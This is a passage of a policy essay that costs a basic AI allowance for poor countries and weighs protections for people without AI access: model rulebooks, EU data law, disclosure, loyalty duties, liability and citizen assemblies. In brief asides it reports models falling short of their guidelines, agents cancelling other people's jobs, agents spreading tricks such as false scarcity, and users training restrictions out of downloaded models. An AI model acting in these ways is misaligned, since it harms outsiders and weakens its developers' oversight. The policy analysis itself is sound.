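One possible minimum would let everyone ask an AI system 20 questions a day and give an agent one longer task a week. In Epoch AI's example, answering a hard science question cost $0.0004 by mid-2026. The calculation assumes that a typical question costs the same and that an agent's task uses as much computing as 500 questions. It also includes a gigabyte of mobile data a month at $2 and a $60 smartphone that lasts three years.

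| Item | Calculation | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Questions | 20 × 365 × $0.0004 | $2.92 |
| Agent tasks | 52 × 500 × $0.0004 | $10.40 |
| **AI only** | | **$13.32** |
| Mobile data | 12 × $2 | $24.00 |
| Smartphone | $60 ÷ 3 | $20.00 |
| **Everything** | | **$57.32** |

Only the price of a question comes from a measurement, and India's computing provides a rough check on it. If a processor that costs $1 an hour gives one answer a second, it gives 3,600 answers an hour, at just under three hundredths of a cent each. The weakest assumption is how much computing the agent's task uses. If it used ten times as much, the AI would cost about $107 a year instead of $13. But many people wouldn't use their full allowance, which would lower the cost.

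For Burkina Faso, the AI alone would cost about $320 million a year, or 1.3 percent of national income. Phones and data would bring the total to nearly $1.4 billion, or 5.7 percent. The World Bank counts 5.6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The AI for all of them would cost about $75 billion, roughly a tenth of what the five American companies were expected to invest in 2026. With phones and data, the total would be about $320 billion. Some people already have phones and data, so the extra spending would be lower.

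If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, then after one year AI of the same quality would cost about $1 per person, while the phone and the data would still cost $44. A government that promised agents near the frontier couldn't count on that saving. The estimate also leaves out electricity, training, and the work of making the system understand Mooré.

People who can't get online can't use an AI allowance. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that 2.2 billion people are offline. Voice services on basic phones would avoid the cost of data and smartphones, but someone would have to pay for the calls. In a village without power, the first $57 per person would probably do more good if it went toward an electricity line, which would also run a clinic's refrigerator.

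### International promises, money and law

A state owes universal basic agency to its citizens, and the poorest states can't afford much of it. Richer countries could share AI's benefits with them by providing money, computing power or access to models. Governments increasingly want to discuss this. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, says 128 delegations raised AI at the United Nations in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries must not become mere users of technology designed elsewhere.

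The UN has proposed a fund but has little power to make anyone pay into it. In February, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to build basic capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion (Daily Tribune, 2026). Spread over 5.6 billion people, that would be a one-time payment of 54 cents each. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists ways to raise money, all of them voluntary. Donors could back bonds with future pledges, so that countries get the money sooner, or forgive debts in return for spending on AI capacity. The fund might also pay out only when countries reach agreed results. That would discourage waste, but countries without reliable power or trained staff would find it hardest to qualify.

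The UN also held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and that closing AI gaps between countries was a recurring theme. The dialogue let countries discuss these gaps but gave them no budget. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN climate conference COP31, calls for AI that is "available to all" for climate work but states that its aims are voluntary and create no new obligations.

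China has gone further legally. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including ten in Africa, signed an agreement in July to set up the organization. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among its objectives. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organization also aims to make AI "benefit all humanity", which is close to the wording of OpenAI's mission. The agreement is a treaty, but these aims don't promise any person or country a particular amount of AI.

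China separately promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programs and cooperation centers for developing countries. This could build skills that people would keep after an AI subscription ended. But a country that relied only on Chinese models would be as exposed to one supplier as a country that relied only on American ones.

In February, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched AI 10 Billion, a plan for African countries. UNDP (2026) says it will "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for a decade by bringing together money from governments, development banks and private investors. They were still being invited to join in October. The plan will begin with five countries and aims to reach twenty by the end of 2027. The money is meant for energy, data and skills as well as AI, so the plan also addresses shortages of the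 other things people need to benefit from AI. One of its examples is a voice service that advises farmers in their own languages.

If the full $1 billion arrived every year, it would come to about 67 cents for each of Africa's 1.5 billion people. That is a twentieth of the AI allowance and about a ninetieth of the cost once a phone and data are included. The same money would pay for Rori for 200 million students.

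## Proposals to protect people who still have no access

Even if AI 10 Billion meets its 2027 target, it will leave out more than thirty African countries. In every country, some people would refuse AI even if it were free. Other proposals try to protect people who don't have a device or an account, including those who don't want one. They put duties on whoever builds or uses an AI system, so they could help the farmer in Burkina Faso before she owns a phone.

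Customers usually notice bad service and can complain or leave. The farmer can't leave a system she doesn't use, and she may not know it exists, so these protections depend on somebody else noticing the harm and having a reason to act.

### What model rules say about outsiders

Suppose the grain trader asks Claude to haggle for him. Under the January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the farmer but shouldn't represent her interests. It shouldn't falsely tell her that nobody else is buying, but it could keep quiet about a better price in the next district and still hold out for $21 a sack.

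Anthropic generally prefers to train good judgment into Claude rather than give it strict rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Judgment may help the farmer in a situation that no rule covers, but if Claude weighs her interests and decides against her, she or an outsider will struggle to show that it weighed them wrongly.

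The document also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company has other models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit it. People affected by a model they don't use can't easily find out whether the document covers it.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on principles and levels of authority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits only where people need protection. According to Mowshowitz, the passage on the highest level of rules, which customers can't override, now emphasizes privacy violations and lawbreaking more and physical harm less. If the farmer's lender built a chatbot on an OpenAI model, those rules should stop it from reading her loan file to a neighbor. Whether they would stop it from unfairly turning her down depends more on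 her country's lending laws.

Another rule at that level requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test or a simulation. A model that mistakes a real loan book for an exercise could do outsiders a lot of harm. Under the new text, the model also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden work.

Newsroom America reports that in the October 2026 version, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. But strengthening one person's agency can weaken another's. A model that helps the trader understand the farmer's finances and act on them makes him more capable at her expense. The examples that Mowshowitz quotes are about users, such as someone who might regret sending an angry email. But OpenAI says that when it is unclear how to apply the Spec, its preamble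 should help. The preamble contains the company's mission to benefit all of humanity, which could sometimes tip a close decision in an outsider's favor.

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow their written guidelines. OpenAI has tested its models against the Spec and published the prompts it used. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the prompts mix routine and complex scenarios, were written by AI and reviewed by experts, and showed improvement in early results. Outside researchers have run similar tests. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

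Such tests cover many kinds of rule, so a model could score well overall and still treat outsiders badly. Paliskara and Namchittai counted how often agents cancelled other people's jobs, which is closer to what the farmer needs to know, but those people were fellow users with their own agents.

The developer spends money on training a model to follow these rules, and loses customers when the model refuses to help them. The developer also enforces the rules, but this enforcement is weak because a trader who finds Claude too restrictive can switch to a less restrictive model, or download one and train the restrictions out. Model rules therefore protect the farmer best against people who don't much care which model they use.

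### A route that doesn't need AI

European law gives people some protection against automated decisions, whether or not they use AI themselves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company generally can't use a computer alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The regulation makes exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

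In December 2023, the EU's highest court applied this to credit scores that a German company, SCHUFA, calculated for banks. It ruled that producing a score counts as making the decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the loan. In 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result. The farmer's lender may well have a similar arrangement with whoever supplies its model. Burkina Faso has a data protection law and an authority to enforce it, but she could complain only after learning that a model had scored her.

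Having a human involved in a decision doesn't guarantee much protection. From 2014, Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software, but the Polish rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. The software may have been right most of the time, but clerks with long queues and supervisors to answer to also have good reasons to accept its decisions. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the system's legal basis.

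A right to a non-digital route can also fail in practice, because it depends on staff to answer phones and open counters. In 2022, France's highest administrative court ruled that the government could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who had difficulty and offered another route to those who still couldn't manage. More than two years later, the country's public ombudsman was still describing people who had lost jobs or benefits because their online applications had stalled.

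The wording of an exception matters too. India's 2016 law on its national ID number requires officials to offer people who haven't been assigned a number another way to identify themselves. This did little to help the families in Jharkhand who lost food because nobody had linked a number to their rations.

Denmark seems to have managed the change better. Since 2014 it has sent official letters to people's digital mailboxes by default, but people who can't use one can apply for an exemption and get paper letters instead. Roughly one adult in twenty has done so. But paper letters depend on a delivery service that fewer and fewer people use. The national postal company stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025, and a private company took over.

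Providers can share such a route to keep the cost per person from rising as others leave it. If five banks each have 200 customers in a town who need a counter, separate branches at $100,000 a year each cost $500 per customer, while one shared branch at the same price costs $100 per customer. British banks have opened more than 100 shared hubs on roughly this principle, with a common counter and visits from each bank's staff. The banks pay for the hubs and presumably recover the money from all their customers. The financial regulator can fine a bank that neglects its duties concerning cash, but a customer who needs to discuss a loan in person has much weaker protection.

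The farmer's situation is different because she already meets the loan officer and the trader face to face, and both of them use the AI. She needs someone with the authority to change what the model recommends, which a right to in-person service wouldn't give her.

### Rules for unequal bargains

In Project Deal, people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, so it might help to tell them. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents disclose their purpose and whom they act for, and that platforms disclose how they treat agents. Their argument is about consumers who would benefit from having an agent, but people without one could use the same information. If the farmer knew that the messages came from software working for the trader, she might be more suspicious of its friendly advice about when to sell. EU law already requires companies to design AI systems so that people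 learn they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.

Telling people how capable an agent is would be harder. Liang and Xu's negotiations showed that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it bargains, so a useful label would have to be based on a test of bargaining. Somebody would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updated the model.

Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it and ended up worse off. Disclosure also helps only people who have an alternative. The farmer could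 learn everything about the trader's agent and still have nobody else to sell to.

Another proposal is to match agents of similar ability. A marketplace could give both sides the same model, or pair agents by their test results as chess sites pair players. People who had paid for a better agent would lose their advantage, and the marketplace would have to stop them from using that agent in private and typing in what it suggests. Pairing by ability could also leave farmers with weak agents dealing only with buyers whose agents were equally weak, so they might never reach the large buyers who pay most. Equal agents also wouldn't make the farmer more patient in bargaining.

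Matching the two sides' agents does not help somebody who has no agent. The simplest equivalent is a fixed price, which protects bad hagglers as well as good ones. Burkina Faso's cotton farmers have something similar, a guaranteed price announced before each season. A guaranteed price for sorghum would leave the trader's agent little to bargain over. But farmers sell cotton to a handful of companies that the government can watch, and sorghum to many small traders who could quietly pay less. If the market price fell below the guarantee, these traders might stop buying unless the government made up the difference.

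### Loyalty and liability

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and the law could require the same of an AI agent's provider. A provider whose agent steered users towards a company paying commission would then break the law. There is some evidence that such duties work between people. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared American states with different rules for brokers who sell annuities, a kind of retirement investment. Where brokers had to put clients first, the products they sold had risk-adjusted returns about a quarter of a percentage point higher per year.

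But a duty of loyalty protects the client, so the more loyal the trader's agent is, the harder it will push the farmer. Sharp and colleagues worry that companies' agents could spread tricks such as false scarcity and hidden information faster than any sales team, and a perfectly loyal agent might use all of them. People without agents need limits on what a loyal agent may do to the other side. Contract law in many countries already sets some, such as rules against fraud.

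Liability makes somebody pay when those limits fail. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so companies in Canada can't easily blame the software.

An outsider usually has a harder case because she has no conversation to show a judge. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules on defective products cover software, including AI, and protect anyone a product injures, whether or not they bought or used it. The rules cover death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, so an applicant whom a faulty model wrongly turned down would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission also proposed a law that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving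 AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Proof is a serious obstacle. LaCroix points out that people can sometimes observe what happened without being able to prove it to a court. The farmer knows that the lender refused her and that her neighbor, whose harvest was worse, got a loan, but she can't show that the model caused it.

Even if everyone harmed had a good case, few would sue over a small sum. Suppose a fault in the lender's model costs 1,000 farmers $40 each, and fixing it would cost the lender $5,000. If only ten farmers win compensation, the lender pays $400, which is cheaper than fixing the fault. But if a cooperative or a regulator can sue on behalf of all 1,000, the lender could owe $40,000, and fixing the fault becomes the cheaper option. For people without access, the right to sue as a group may therefore matter more than the size of the compensation.

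### A say in the rules

Developers have begun asking the public how models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

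This is good evidence that developers can use public input without making a model worse. But the organisers recruited people who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region, and then screened out those who weren't familiar with AI, because an earlier trial without the screening had produced more confused or off-topic suggestions. The screening was understandable, but it excluded many of the people least likely to use the product. The pilot study for OpenAI's early 2025 Spec had a similar limit, since Maginative reports that its feedback came from more than 1,000 users.

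Random selection can reach people who are offline if somebody goes out to find them. For the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate crisis, organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups near each place found candidates, often by talking to people in the street, and a second lottery chose the members. The groups also provided internet access and interpreters, so members could take part without having a computer or speaking English. The assembly presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but no government had agreed to act on it.

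Farmers much like the one in Burkina Faso have already judged a new technology this way. In January 2006, 45 farmers in Sikasso, a cotton region in neighboring Mali, spent five days questioning experts about genetically modified crops, while local radio broadcast the hearings. They voted against introducing the crops and asked for more research on local seeds. Almost three years later, Mali's parliament passed a law regulating the use of genetically modified organisms. The farmers had understood the subject well enough to reach a clear position, but they had no power to make anyone follow it.

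An assembly on model rules would face the same problem, and the government that receives its advice may not control the developer. A developer could give the assembly's recommendations more force by promising in advance to adopt them or explain publicly why not. Mowshowitz suggests a similar commitment in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He wants Anthropic always to consult the constitution's lead author and the latest version of Claude Opus before changing it, and to say so publicly if it overrides either of them. Anthropic already thanks outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Mowshowitz's proposal would guarantee the model a hearing, but it wouldn't guarantee one to people without access.

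Permanent advocates could do more than an assembly that meets once. Many American states pay a public advocate to argue for households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices, often through a charge on the companies. The advocate can demand documents and challenge the regulator's decision in court. An advocate for people affected by AI could have similar powers, and developers could fund the office according to their revenue. The office might still focus on the people who call it most, probably users with complaints, so it would need staff who travel to places it gets no calls from.

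Assemblies are cheap by the standards of AI companies. One that brought together 100 people for ten days would cost $2 million, at $2,000 per person per day including travel and interpreters. But organisers might overlook how much members give up to attend. A farmer can't leave her fields for ten days at harvest if nobody else can do the work, even if she is paid for each day.

### When protection gets in the way

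All these protections could slow down useful services. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. In the case of the clinic dashboards in Burkina Faso, the aid team might never have found the gap in maternity care if it had needed consent from every woman in the registers. The women had much more to gain from the discovery than to lose, provided the team kept their records private.

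Protection can also make providers withdraw the services it is meant to improve. In 2016, Kenya capped bank lending rates at four percentage points above the central bank's rate. Lending to small businesses fell because banks could no longer charge enough to cover the risk, and Kenya repealed the cap in 2019. A lender facing heavy liability for its model might likewise stop serving farmers with few financial records, or go back to using a loan officer who lends mostly to his relatives.

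Another objection is that these proposals treat people without AI as helpless, when many aren't. The lawyer in Paris can look after herself, and a man who refuses to use AI may have thought about it harder than most users. Pattison and colleagues would rather strengthen people's own position by letting their agents act for them. But a right to appeal or to vote in an assembly doesn't assume that anyone is helpless, since it works only if people use it. The objection is stronger against rules that decide for people. For example, a fixed price for sorghum would stop the farmer from selling below it even if she urgently needed cash and the trader wouldn't pay more.

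Pattison and colleagues want platforms to use the least restrictive means available when they restrict agents, and the same test would suit protections for outsiders. Under that test, the dashboards would need strict privacy but no individual consent. The lender could approve loans automatically and have a person review only the refusals. If it refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours. At $3 an hour, they would cost $150, or about 19 cents for each of the 800 loans the lender makes. The reviewer would need enough time and authority to disagree with the model. Otherwise, they might approve its refusals as routinely as the Polish clerks accepted their software's results.
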